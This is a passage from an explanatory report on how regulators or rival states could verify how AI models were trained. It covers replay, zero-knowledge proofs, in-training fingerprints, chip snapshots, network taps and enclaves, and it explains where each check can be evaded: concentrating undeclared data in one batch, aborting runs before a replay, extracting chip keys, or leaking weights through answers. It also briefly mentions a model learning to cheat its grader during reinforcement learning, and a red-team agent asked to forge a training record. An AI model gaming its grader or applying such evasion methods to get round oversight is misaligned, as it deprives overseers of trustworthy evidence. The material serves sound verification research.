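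An auditor can replay the cluster's work on one device, which may be an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer. The device does the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn and then adds their gradients in the order the cluster used. On the cluster, each machine added the gradients from its eight GPUs one after another. The cluster then combined the six machines' totals in pairs:

((*g*₁ + *g*₂) + (*g*₃ + *g*₄)) + (*g*₅ + *g*₆)

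The replay program follows the same grouping. Like the cluster, it calculates averages by multiplying by a fixed fraction rather than dividing, because CPUs and GPUs can round a division differently.

Donaghy and colleagues hope that many people will each check a few steps and together cover the whole run. One H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step at the speed that the training GPUs reached. Since a replay has to start from a checkpoint, it makes sense to replay all 100 steps that follow it. Replaying such a segment would take about a day on an H100 and probably much longer on a laptop, and the run has about 810 segments.

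Making the training reproducible made it about five times slower. On six machines, Gensyn's software processed 217,500 tokens per second, compared with 1,136,000 for an optimized version in PyTorch. On a single machine, the PyTorch version was 6.8 times as fast as Gensyn's. The gap is smaller on six machines because the PyTorch version loses more of its speed when machines communicate over a slow network.

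These figures exclude hashing. With a hash at every step, as in the real run, the speed on six machines fell to 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. Gensyn also saved time by using 8-bit numbers for most of the heavy arithmetic, while the PyTorch version used 16-bit numbers. When both used 16 bits, Gensyn's software was nearly nine times slower on six machines. Better software could reduce the slowdown, but at present few commercial developers would accept it for a large run.

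Gensyn has a commercial interest in showing that this works. Its page *Verde* describes a worldwide market in computing power that needs a way to check the work of untrusted suppliers. According to its *Verde Verification System In Production*, the company already uses Verde and RepOps in Judge, a product that verifies evaluations for a prediction market.

Donaghy and colleagues call the model fully auditable and have released the training code and the audit program, but they describe RepOps as proprietary. If the trainer and the auditor use the same closed library, an error or hidden feature in it could affect both runs equally, and the hashes would still match. An independently written version of the operations would make a match more convincing.

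The OPEN-1B paper reports no outside audit. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (2026) gave its best poster award to work on reproducible operations by researchers from Gensyn and New York University, but the award recognized the method and was not a check of this run. Donaghy and colleagues write that the final hash "definitively proves" that they trained the model exactly as declared, but it can prove this only after independent auditors have replayed the steps behind it.

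### Faulty chips

Even reproducible software gives the wrong answer if a faulty chip alters the numbers without raising an error, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report of six interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate that such an error occurred every week or two during Gemini's training.

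To study real faults, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired them with 15 healthy ones. The healthy machines all gave identical results for the same calculation, so any difference had to come from a fault. On the worst machine, about 3% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong. Three of the faulty machines made no errors in that test. The errors often came in bursts, separated by long periods of correct work.

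The effect on each update was fairly small, and the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size. But when the researchers let errors accumulate during pre-training, the weights drifted away from those on the healthy machines. The loss stayed almost the same, so an engineer watching only the loss would have missed the problem.

Most models fine-tuned on faulty machines did about as well as those fine-tuned on healthy ones. But one model's loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on a reading-comprehension task, and it scored zero, compared with 91% for the healthy machine's model. These experiments probably exaggerate the effect on a large cluster, where a faulty machine would share the work with thousands of good chips, because each model trained entirely on a faulty machine.

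An exact replay on healthy hardware exposes any corruption that changed the recorded weights, because the hashes won't match. If the replay allows a tolerance, a small corruption can pass as ordinary rounding noise. Replaying on the original machine isn't reliable either, since the fault may not recur. One machine in the study made errors at every step under one test, but only rarely when more frequent checks reduced its workload.

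Ma and colleagues also tried adding checksums to matrix multiplications, but these didn't detect the errors reliably. They conclude that repeating the computation may be the best way to detect them. A trainer could do this during the run by having spare machines repeat another group's share of each step and comparing the gradients. This would catch some errors before they entered the weights, whereas an auditor who samples segments afterwards would probably miss an isolated error.

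Studies from 2026 look for protection that takes less computation. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, examined intermittent faults in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Some faults caused brief jumps in the loss, and others changed the weights permanently. Their method flags potentially harmful updates and repeats only the latest step, which limited the damage.

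In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced faults while training two models with about a billion weights or fewer. When the model was processing text, errors did lasting damage mainly in the attention calculations, which determine how much each token influences the others. Repeating those calculations and adding two other safeguards kept training close to normal and increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76%.

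These methods aim to prevent harm to the model, so they may let harmless errors through. A run could therefore produce a good model and still fail an exact replay. The verifier can then search for the first bad step and resume the replay from the next recorded checkpoint to see whether the rest of the run is correct. If the errors all come from one machine, a fault is more likely than cheating. But a dishonest trainer could blame a deliberate change on a broken chip, and the hardware test records that might show whether the chip was faulty would normally come from the trainer.

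## Proofs and fingerprints made while training runs

A verifier needs the weights and data to replay training, and a foreign verifier will rarely get them. A trainer could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the verifier that it carried out a computation correctly, without revealing anything else about the private numbers involved. A less demanding method is to keep a fingerprint of every update and immediately repeat a random few, before the old weights disappear.

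### Proving one gradient step

The one-weight model from earlier predicts *wx* and has the gradient *x*(*wx* − *y*). The trainer starts with *w* = 1, trains on the example *x* = 1, *y* = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, and gets the new weight *w*′ = 0.9. It wants to prove that it computed this update correctly while revealing only the learning rate.

It first publishes three commitments: A to the old weight, D to the example and B to the new weight. Each one includes a secret random number. Without it, the verifier could guess a likely weight, compute its commitment and see whether the two matched. The trainer then proves that it knows four numbers *w*, *x*, *y* and *w*′ that match these commitments and satisfy four small equations:

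*p* = *w* · *x* (here 1 = 1 · 1)

*e* = *p* − *y* (1 = 1 − 0)

*g* = *e* · *x* (1 = 1 · 1)

*w*′ = *w* − 0.1*g* (0.9 = 1 − 0.1)

Cryptographers call such equations constraints, and the number of constraints largely determines how long a proof takes. A training step of a large language model needs so many constraints that the verifier can't check them one at a time. Proof systems instead combine them so that one check at a random point covers them all.

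A trainer might claim that two committed lists are both (3, 5) when the second is really (3, 6). Straight lines through the lists, with the first number at position 0 and the second at position 1, are 3 + 2*r* and 3 + 3*r*, which meet only at *r* = 0. If the verifier compares the lines at an *r* picked at random from about 2²⁵⁵ values, the trainer has practically no chance of passing. Longer lists need one more variable each time the length doubles, so a list of a million numbers needs 20.

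The proof of the second step starts from B and ends at a new commitment, the proof of the third starts from that commitment, and so on. A verifier who holds the first and last commitments then knows that an unbroken series of correct updates connects them. For a model trained with Adam, each commitment also has to cover the optimizer's running averages. The trainer can merge the proofs from a long run into a single short proof by proving that it checked all the earlier ones.

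A full chain of this kind would have no gaps between samples, so one undeclared document in one batch out of 100,000 would break the chain. A verifier who replays only a tenth of the segments would miss that batch nine times out of ten. The chain would still prove only a process claim, so documents planted in the committed data would pass verification.

### From small networks to language models

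The early systems, from 2023 and 2024, are now mainly of historical interest. The first practical one handled logistic regression, a simple statistical model. When Liang, Guo and colleagues reran it on their own hardware for *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the proof took ten minutes for about a thousand weights, and the commitments took another hour.

zkDL, also from 2023, proved updates to networks with tens of millions of weights. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, cite a time of less than a second per update for 10 million weights. Kaizen, from 2024, proved complete gradient steps for VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10.1 million weights. Each step took 882 seconds to prove, according to Liang and colleagues, although a verifier could check the result in 0.13 seconds. The two times come from separate papers with different set-ups, so they don't establish which system is faster.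 At Kaizen's speed, proving 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years, and OPEN-1B has about 160 times as many weights as VGG-11.

VeriLoRA (2026) reached models with 13 billion weights by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, in which the trainer freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a proving time of about 250 seconds for one step on an A100 GPU. At that rate, a thousand steps would take about 69 hours, which a trainer might accept for an important claim. But the proof starts from the frozen model and does not cover how that model was produced.

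### Exact proofs and rounded training

All these systems prove a slightly different calculation from the one GPUs normally perform. Their proofs use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock, so the trainer multiplies every weight by a fixed scale and rounds it to a whole number. Additions are then exact, and their order doesn't matter. In the earlier example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 1 in such a proof, but to 0 on a chip that uses 32-bit numbers.

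The difference between ordinary GPU arithmetic and the proof's whole-number arithmetic is usually harmless when a trainer wants to prove that a finished model produced a particular answer. In training, each step starts from the rounded result of the last one, so small differences can grow until the two calculations produce quite different weights. A trainer that ran ordinary GPU training and then proved the whole-number version could have a valid proof about a model it never released. To avoid this, it would have to train the model in whole-number arithmetic too.

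Proving what the GPU did is much harder, partly because a useful shortcut for checking matrix multiplication stops working. To check that a matrix *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, a verifier can choose a random vector *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. For matrices with *n* rows and columns, this takes roughly *n*² operations instead of *n*³. But GPUs round their results, and the two calculations add numbers in different orders, so their rounding errors differ and the test can reject a correct product.

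### A design for very large models

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design for proving the GPU's own arithmetic in the pre-training of models with hundreds of billions of weights. It uses the hash chain and secret draw that an earlier section described. The full procedure has five stages:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes one hash that covers the data, the starting weights and a training specification. The specification lists every operation in a step, with its precision, the order of its additions and the random seeds. The verifier sees only its hash, so the model's architecture stays private.
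2. The verifier picks random documents from the committed data. The trainer performs one complete training step on them and proves it, which ties the specification to a computation that its hardware really carried out.
3. During the run, the GPUs hash six arrays of intermediate numbers in every layer at every step. A separate device hashes the messages that pass between machines, to make it harder for the trainer to invent a run that never took place.
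4. After the draw, the trainer reloads the weights for a chosen step, repeats the step on its GPUs, and gives the intermediate numbers to a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This is software that runs a public checking program on private inputs and produces a proof that the program ran correctly.
5. The checking program compares the numbers with the published hashes, then recomputes a random selection of them.

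The worked example is a small network with two layers, each on its own machine. Suppose the first machine multiplies an input row (1, 2) by a column of weights (3, −1) and gets 1. It then applies an activation function, which here replaces negative numbers with zero. This leaves the 1 unchanged, and the first machine sends it to the second.

If the verifier selects this entry, the checking program confirms that (1, 2) belongs to the committed inputs, (3, −1) to the committed weights and 1 to the committed outputs. It recalculates 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) and applies the activation function to the result. It also checks that the same 1 appears at the right place in the message that the network device hashed.

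The update works the same way. Suppose the second machine sends back a gradient of 0.5 for that output. The gradient for the two weights is then 0.5 × (1, 2), or (0.5, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weights must be (2.95, −1.1), and the program checks these against the committed weights for the next step.

To reproduce the GPU's rounding, the program splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits. These are whole numbers, so a proof can handle them exactly and apply the chip's rounding rule. One multiplication and addition together take about 90 constraints. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so the program can look up the result of an activation function in a table, which takes fewer constraints.

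Even with this method, a full check of one large matrix product would need about 5 × 10¹³ constraints, too many for current systems. So the program recomputes only 4,605 random entries out of about 34 million. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. But if only one entry is wrong, the program will detect it about once in 7,300 attempts.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate these costs for a model with 405 billion weights:

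| What the trainer proves | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| One whole step, through all 126 layers | 7 hours | $14,000 |

The figure for a whole step looks too low because it is calculated for 2,048 tokens, while real batches contain millions. Each entry in a weight gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, so a proof for a real step would need many more constraints unless the verifier also sampled which parts of the batch to check.

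The design suits rules about total computation particularly well, such as the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The trainer declares a limit in advance, and each proof adds the step's operations to a running total and confirms that the total is still below the limit. Large violations are also easy to find. If a trainer used ten times as much data as it declared, each random check of the input would have a 90% chance of finding undeclared text, so two checks would catch it 99% of the time. Catching a trainer that used only 10% too much with the same reliability would take 49 checks.

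### The estimate of 2–10%

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2–10% to the cost of training. Nobody has built the whole system, and only the largest part of this estimate is based on measurements, the slowdown from making the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order. When they trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 GPUs, the fixed order made training take 1.6% longer with passages of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% longer with passages of 8,192.

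That test used only one way of dividing the work. Large runs often also split individual matrices among several GPUs, and the available settings for doing this in a fixed order reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%. The team thinks custom software could avoid most of this loss, but someone would still have to write it and test it in a full run. The figures for the remaining overhead, mainly from hashing, are projections.

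In 2025, Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this estimate for the older systems but not for their own. However, much of the saving comes from proving only a small part of the run. At $14,000 per step, proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the $100 million they assume for the training itself. Their example budget of $326,000 covers proofs of only ten complete steps, along with 10,000 single operations and 600 checks of one or more layers.

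Such a sample is unlikely to catch a small, targeted change. Suppose the trainer secretly adds 300 documents to one of the 100,000 batches. Ten complete steps chosen at random have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including that batch. Proving 1,000 complete steps would raise the chance to 1% but cost $14 million, more than the entire estimated overhead. Checking only the inputs of many steps would cost less than proving them in full, but a trainer could evade this check by committing to the permitted batch and falsifying a single operation later in the step. The paper describes the method as able to detect large-scale cheating but not to rule out a single bad step.

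The design also omits mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, so the trainer can't list the exact operations beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the proof would have to cover how the model generated its own training text and how the grader scored it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe how they might add both, but leave this for later work. Many of the strongest models use both methods, so the present design would cover at most part of their training.

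They think a usable first version could be ready in about three years. The greatest risk is the backward pass, because nobody has proved one for a full language model in a GPU's own arithmetic. One passage in the paper claims that nobody has proved a backward pass for any network with more than a million weights, but this seems to overlook Kaizen. If the floating-point version has a fundamental obstacle, they expect they will need to redesign the protocol.

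### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma have already run their system on language models. They designed it mainly for researchers who want to show that a published result came from the data they declared, for example that they didn't train on the test questions. Like the replay schemes, the system repeats a random sample of updates, but it does this during the run, so the trainer doesn't need to store checkpoints.

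A prover program runs on the same machine as the training program. Before each update, it records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer values and the batch. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer values. It then derives a random number from these records, so the trainer can't predict which updates will be replayed. In 1% of cases, the number triggers a replay, in which the prover repeats the update from the old values and compares the results.

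The prover uses the same hardware and compiled code both times, which avoids rounding differences between machines. However, a chip with a constant fault could make the same mistake in the replay, and the wrong result would then pass the check.

#### Fingerprints of the weights

At every training step, the prover multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns (a projection) and hashes the smaller result. An ordinary hash of all the weights would slow training down.

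Suppose a row of weights is (3, 0, 3) and the random matrix has a single column, (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The projection is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. If a cheater raises the middle weight to 0.3, the projection becomes 3.2 and the hash changes. To hide this, the cheater must change at least one other weight in the row, such as by lowering the first to 2.7. With *l* random columns, any hidden change must alter at least *l* + 1 weights in the row. A replay also compares one randomly chosen weight directly, which is more likely to reveal a change that affects many weights.

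The records form a signed hash chain, and the prover replaces its signing key after each record. The records also contain a short hash for every stretch of text above a minimum length. A verifier who has a test question can compute its hashes and search for them in the records. This finds only exact copies, since a paraphrase has different hashes.

The prover also records the size and hash of the training code. Otherwise the trainer could store forbidden text in the code, and the declared data would still look complete.

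#### Tests

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights on one or two GPUs. For a model with 2.02 billion weights on two H100s, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The slowdown for OPEN-1B was much larger, roughly fivefold. But Liu and Sharma's measurements covered only about 100 million tokens and don't show how well the system would work on thousands of GPUs.

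If each step has a 1% chance of being replayed, the prover catches a single false update 1% of the time. If 300 separate updates are false, it catches at least one 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). In the experiments, detection rates for undeclared text closely followed this kind of calculation and were almost 100% for amounts large enough to poison a model. Those experiments spread the text evenly over the run, but a trainer that put 300 undeclared documents in one batch would escape detection 99% of the time.

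In theory, direct edits to the weights are harder to catch than extra training data. The replay compares all the optimizer values, so it would detect the effect of extra data on Adam's running averages, but a direct edit can leave those averages unchanged. If the edit also leaves the projection unchanged, only the comparison of one random weight can reveal it. If such an edit changes 1,000 of 2 billion weights, the chance of catching it at that step is 1% × 1/2,000,000, or 1 in 200 million.

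A useful edit of this kind may be hard to find in practice. Liu and Sharma tried to change a 100-million-weight model's answers on chosen text without changing its projection or its other answers. The fingerprint detected every attempt, and the closer they kept the projection to the original, the less they could change the chosen answers without damaging the others. These results are encouraging, but a determined attacker might do better with other methods.

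#### Trusting the prover

The prover runs on a machine that the trainer controls, and it holds the secret keys used to sign the records and help determine the draws. Liu and Sharma therefore obfuscate the prover, scrambling its code so that the keys are hard to extract and the code is hard to change. They assume that the trainer can't forge, copy or modify the prover. If that assumption is false, the other protections fail too. A trainer with the keys could sign the record of an invented run, or skip the replays and record that they had all passed.

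This may be good enough for a research leaderboard, because few people would spend months breaking a program for a better ranking. A company that wanted to hide an illegal training run would have far more reason to try, and a government would have more resources. Either could study its own copy of the program for as long as it liked.

Parts of the prover run in the same Python process as the trainer's code, which might alter them. Liu and Sharma added checks against this but describe them as "best-effort". They did not carry out a full security audit, but they gave a packaged copy to an AI agent based on the model Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a valid record of false training. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours, which is weak evidence about what a team of specialists could do.

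They suggest running the trusted part in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, so the verifier could rely on cryptography instead of obfuscation. Another option would be to keep the keys in secure hardware. The low overheads they report are for the obfuscated version.

Restarts would cause a further problem in large runs. The security argument holds only if each run gets one attempt and an aborted attempt counts as a failure. Otherwise, a dishonest trainer could abort whenever a replay was about to expose cheating, then try again. But honest trainers' runs also crash, as the ByteDance job did. A version for large clusters would need a way to resume after a crash without giving dishonest trainers another attempt.

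If someone later finds a checkpoint from step 60,000, the verifier can compute its projection and confirm that it matches the record for that step. Like a hash, though, the record can't restore a lost state.

### Proving what the final model does

Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, shows that a committed model gets a certain score on a test, without revealing its weights. It does not prove how the model was trained, which avoids the computation such a proof would need. The score might be the average loss on medical text, the difference in the model's performance between two groups of people, or the rate at which the model refuses harmful requests.

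The auditor first chooses the type of test and the range of acceptable scores. The trainer then commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the test passages only after this commitment, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit them. The trainer runs the model on the passages and proves the score. The proof works backwards from the score, reducing the claim about each layer's output to claims about its input and weights. Finally, the auditor checks the remaining claims against the passages and the commitments.

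Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and passages of 512 tokens, and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model. The auditor can check any of these proofs in under half a second. The team did not time complete proofs, but measured individual operations on artificial numbers, estimated some others from those measurements, and added up the times for each model. The proof also uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so the proven score may differ slightly from the released model's.

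The paper compares these times with Kaizen's 882 seconds for one step of a far smaller network. But Kaizen proves that an update was correct, while zkLLMPoT runs the finished model once and leaves out the backward pass, the optimizer and the training data. The time it takes doesn't depend on the length of the training because it doesn't cover any of the training steps.

For some claims, a verifier needs only a proof that the model's loss is below a set limit. In earlier research that Liang and colleagues cite, extra training on biomedical text reduced a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor who set the limit at 1.1 could confirm that a model had reached the better level. The proof would be equally valid whether the trainer had used the declared data, used stolen medical records, or copied someone else's model.

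A proof about the final model doesn't cover any earlier state. It can't show whether the model at step 60,000 gave detailed help with a crime before fine-tuning taught it to refuse, or whether a faulty chip corrupted the weights at step 30,000 and later training repaired most of the damage. It also can't show whether the model learned to cheat its grader during reinforcement learning before a later stage removed the habit.

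The same method could examine an earlier state if the trainer had saved its weights and committed to them at the time. At the speeds in the paper, committing to a 13-billion-weight model takes about half an hour on one GPU, so a trainer could easily do this at ten steps named in advance. Years later, an auditor could choose questions about crime and get a proven score for the model at step 60,000 without seeing its weights. The auditor would also need evidence that this checkpoint belonged to the run that produced the released model, such as a replay, a chain of proofs or a record like Liu and Sharma's. Otherwise, the trainer could have committed to an unrelated, harmless model.

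## Evidence from hardware the trainer does not control

A trainer can keep an accurate record of one run while secretly conducting another. Suppose a company trains a model on its declared data, commits to every checkpoint and passes every replay. It could also use other chips to train a second model on forbidden data, or to continue training a copy of a declared checkpoint. The record of the first run would still be accurate, so checking it more thoroughly wouldn't reveal the second run.

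*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into several parts: checking that the declared work happened as described, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Replays and proofs mostly deal with the declared work. To rule out other work, the verifier needs evidence from the chips, cables or power supply, collected by something the trainer can't secretly alter.

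### Snapshots on the chip

Shavit proposes that the chips keep a log. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds part of the weights, called a shard. At random moments, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the chip, copy its shard to the trainer's storage and hash the shard. The firmware would keep the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or sign it and send it to a server the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a trainer who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

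An inspector later examines randomly chosen chips, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. The inspector checks each chip's serial number, reads the hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's protections, but expects most such attacks to leave visible damage.

The trainer must then account for every hash the inspector finds by supplying the original shard, which has to match the hash, and the training transcript that supposedly produced the shard. Replaying the transcript from the nearest earlier checkpoint should give weights that closely match the shard. To pass off a snapshot from a forbidden run as part of a permitted one, the trainer would need a false transcript that leads to the same weights.

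Shavit suggests two rules to make forging a transcript harder. The chip would log a commitment to the data order and settings before training, when nobody can know which weights a snapshot will capture. The trainer would also have to generate its starting weights from a short seed with a public random generator. Otherwise, the trainer could claim that a snapshot showed only random starting weights, or present one long run as several short ones. Even with these rules, nobody has proved that forgery is impossible. Like Choi and colleagues' seed rule, the commitment doesn't work for reinforcement learning.

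A snapshot doesn't preserve a lost training state, because it covers only one shard and the trainer holds the only copy. But if the trainer also kept full checkpoints, a matching snapshot is good evidence that they came from a real run on that chip.

### How many chips to inspect

In one of Shavit's examples, a trainer owns 100,000 H100 chips and uses some of them for a forbidden run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. At full speed, the run takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips for a year. Each chip takes snapshots at random times, once every ten days on average, so it has about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of taking none in a 30-day inspection period.

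A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 0.314% chance of belonging to the run and, if it does, at least a 95% chance of holding a snapshot from it. Multiplying these gives *q* = 0.00298, the chance that one inspection finds evidence. The chance that *n* inspections find some is

1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*

The chance of detection reaches 90% at 771 inspections a year, or about 63 a month. Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps the trainer, because inspectors get more chances to find one of them. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely, since it spreads the same number of snapshots over more chips.

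The inspections become impractical for small runs. A run the size of GPT-3's (3.14 × 10²³ operations) would require about 24,300 inspections a year. A snapshot also counts as evidence only if it is taken after the run passes the legal limit. If the limit were 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, the 90% figure would apply to runs of at least twice that size.

A secret fine-tuning job would be even harder to find. Using 64 of the 100,000 chips for two days may be enough to teach a model to refuse questions it used to answer, and would leave snapshots on only about 12 of them. A year of 771 inspections would have about a 9% chance of selecting one of those 12, even if the hashes stayed on the chips throughout.

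Inspection looks more feasible for very large runs. Shavit considers a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Finding a run of about 10²⁵ operations among them would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

This assumes that every chip is registered and has suitable firmware, but many older chips lack the necessary security features. The firmware would also have to find the weights in memory, and nobody has a reliable way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit therefore expects some chips to be exempt at first, and the guarantee would not cover them.

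### Watching the cables

A separate monitoring device avoids some of these problems because both sides can examine its design and attach it to chips already in use. A network tap, for example, copies the data passing through a cable, and the information it can reveal depends on where it is installed.

Taps between individual chips would capture the most, including the programs sent to each chip. But these connections carry about a terabyte per second, and manufacturers often build them into the same package as the chip, so they would have to redesign the hardware to add taps. Taps between servers are more practical but miss whatever happens inside a server. They could also store only a sample of the traffic, because at about 100 GB per second, a one-terabyte drive would fill in ten seconds.

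Encryption would make the recordings useless unless the trainer shared the keys, at least inside a secure facility. Interpreting the data is harder. Baker and colleagues describe proving that a cluster ran only the declared program as an unsolved problem, even with good recordings. The trainer also needs to know that the taps aren't being used to spy on it, and the verifier needs to know that the trainer hasn't altered them.

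*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps only at the edge of the data centre, on every cable to the outside world. A device would hash everything that enters or leaves and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the trainer keeps the data. Later, the verifier would pick some hashes, and the trainer would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where a replay would check that the declared work explains that data. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

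Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter, which divides a beam of light, gives the trainer a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the trainer can confirm that the verifier gets only hashes. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a value before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two.

The device can't detect a secret run inside the data centre, but it is meant to stop the results from getting out. It could still help when the trainer serves a model to customers from the same building, because replaying the model's answers with the declared weights should show a mismatch if the model isn't the declared one. A model that the company trained and used only inside the building could stay hidden.

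Some information could also leak out within ordinary answers if replays have to tolerate small numerical differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, someone could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a centre with 200,000 GPUs in under three days. Exact reproducibility would prevent most of this leakage. The design also assumes that guards and inspectors have ruled out every other connection.

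### Accounting for the chips' time

A verifier could measure how much work a cluster's chips did, without reading the cluster's data. Suppose 1,000 chips run for 30 days, which is 720,000 chip-hours. If the verifier estimates from a replay that the declared training needed only 576,000, the remaining 144,000 would be enough for a secret run on 200 chips for all 30 days.

Power meters can show whether the chips were running, but even an honest trainer loses time to crashes and slow connections. Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The verifier would therefore have to know how efficient the run should have been, and a trainer could exaggerate the run's inefficiency to hide other work. The trainer might also slow a secret run by about 20% to make its power use look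 like that of a model answering customers.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses a more detailed signal, the electric current supplied to an NVIDIA H200 chip. It cites recordings of training, model use and non-AI work, including training hidden within declared service to customers. Hidden training of this kind is the right test for detecting a secret parallel run, but a single chip is much easier to monitor than a cluster of thousands.

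Limiting the connections between chips may be more reliable than recognising training from power use. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers but not the gradients for a large training run. Inspectors and cameras could check the wiring without seeing any code. However, new training methods might need less communication, and a developer could still do some secret fine-tuning on a group of 128 chips.

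### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected environment on a chip that keeps a program and its data hidden even from the machine's owner. When it starts, the hardware allows only approved system software to load. It then hashes the program and signs the hash with a private key stored in the chip. The signed hash, called an attestation, lets a verifier check which program ran.

For training, the enclave could sign a certificate that lists the hashes of the starting checkpoint, data, code and final checkpoint. If each certificate's starting checkpoint matched the previous certificate's final checkpoint, the certificates would cover a whole run. This would be similar to a chain of zero-knowledge proofs and take far less computation, but the verifier would have to trust the chip as well as the mathematics.

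Enclaves can provide more direct evidence than taps or power meters because they record the computation from the inside. But they don't show whether the declared data were harmful, and a trainer could delete the certificates for a secret run. Baker and colleagues suggest storing a count of certificates on the chip, so that missing ones leave a gap. A trainer could also disguise a model's weights as another kind of data, so the system software would need a way to check what the program was doing.

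The verifier has to trust the companies that designed and made the chip. It also has to believe that the trainer, which keeps the chip in its building, can't extract the chip's private key. With the key, the trainer could sign a certificate for a run that never happened. Researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of chips from leading manufacturers, sometimes with very small budgets. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

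Enclaves are already useful where the parties trust the manufacturer and don't expect an attack by a government. The UK AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check fine-tuning without doing all of it in an enclave. The provider records and hashes its work, and the customer later chooses a range of training steps and network layers for an enclave to repeat. This method has the same weakness as other sampling methods, and it can't reveal work that the provider never recorded.

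### A data centre both sides trust

Two rival states might not trust any chip inside the trainer's building, so they could set up a small separate data centre for replays. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the verifier supplies and operates the computers, while the trainer controls what leaves the site. The trainer can block radio signals, inspect the cables and search people on their way out.

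As in Shavit's design, the computers would compare the trainer's records with the hashes the verifier already holds, replay the chosen segments and report only whether the checks passed. They could also run tests such as Choi and colleagues' memory test.

The same data centre could also test how a committed checkpoint behaves. If the verifier wanted to read the answers and ask follow-up questions, the trainer would have to let more than a single pass-or-fail result leave the site. Each extra piece of information could reveal something confidential.

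The centre needn't be very large. Olmo 3's main training stages took 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs. If the verifier divided such a run into 1,000 segments, 100 similar chips could replay 29 of them in about two weeks. By the earlier sampling formula, replaying 29 segments would give a 95% chance of finding a problem that affected a tenth of them all.

Choosing the chips is harder. A replay matches best on the kind of chip the trainer used, but the verifier may suspect that chip of containing a hidden fault or backdoor. Simulating the chip on other hardware could cost about 10,000 times as much, according to an expert Baker and colleagues interviewed. Reproducible software like Gensyn's would largely solve this problem, because the verifier could use chips from a supplier it trusts and still expect an exact match.

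A trusted data centre examines only what the trainer brings to it, so it can't detect a parallel run on its own. Detecting one would also require chip snapshots, taps or other evidence of what the trainer's machines did.

### How soon this could work

Scher and Thiergart estimate how long it would take to design and introduce several of these tools:

| Tool | Time needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
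| Register of training transcripts | Under 1 year | Keeping the records confidential |
| Network and power sensors | 1–3 years | Making enough of them for millions of chips |
| Secure enclaves | 1–4 years | Existing chips may not be secure enough |
| Secure processor attached to each AI chip | 2–5 years | Making the processor and its case tamper-proof |

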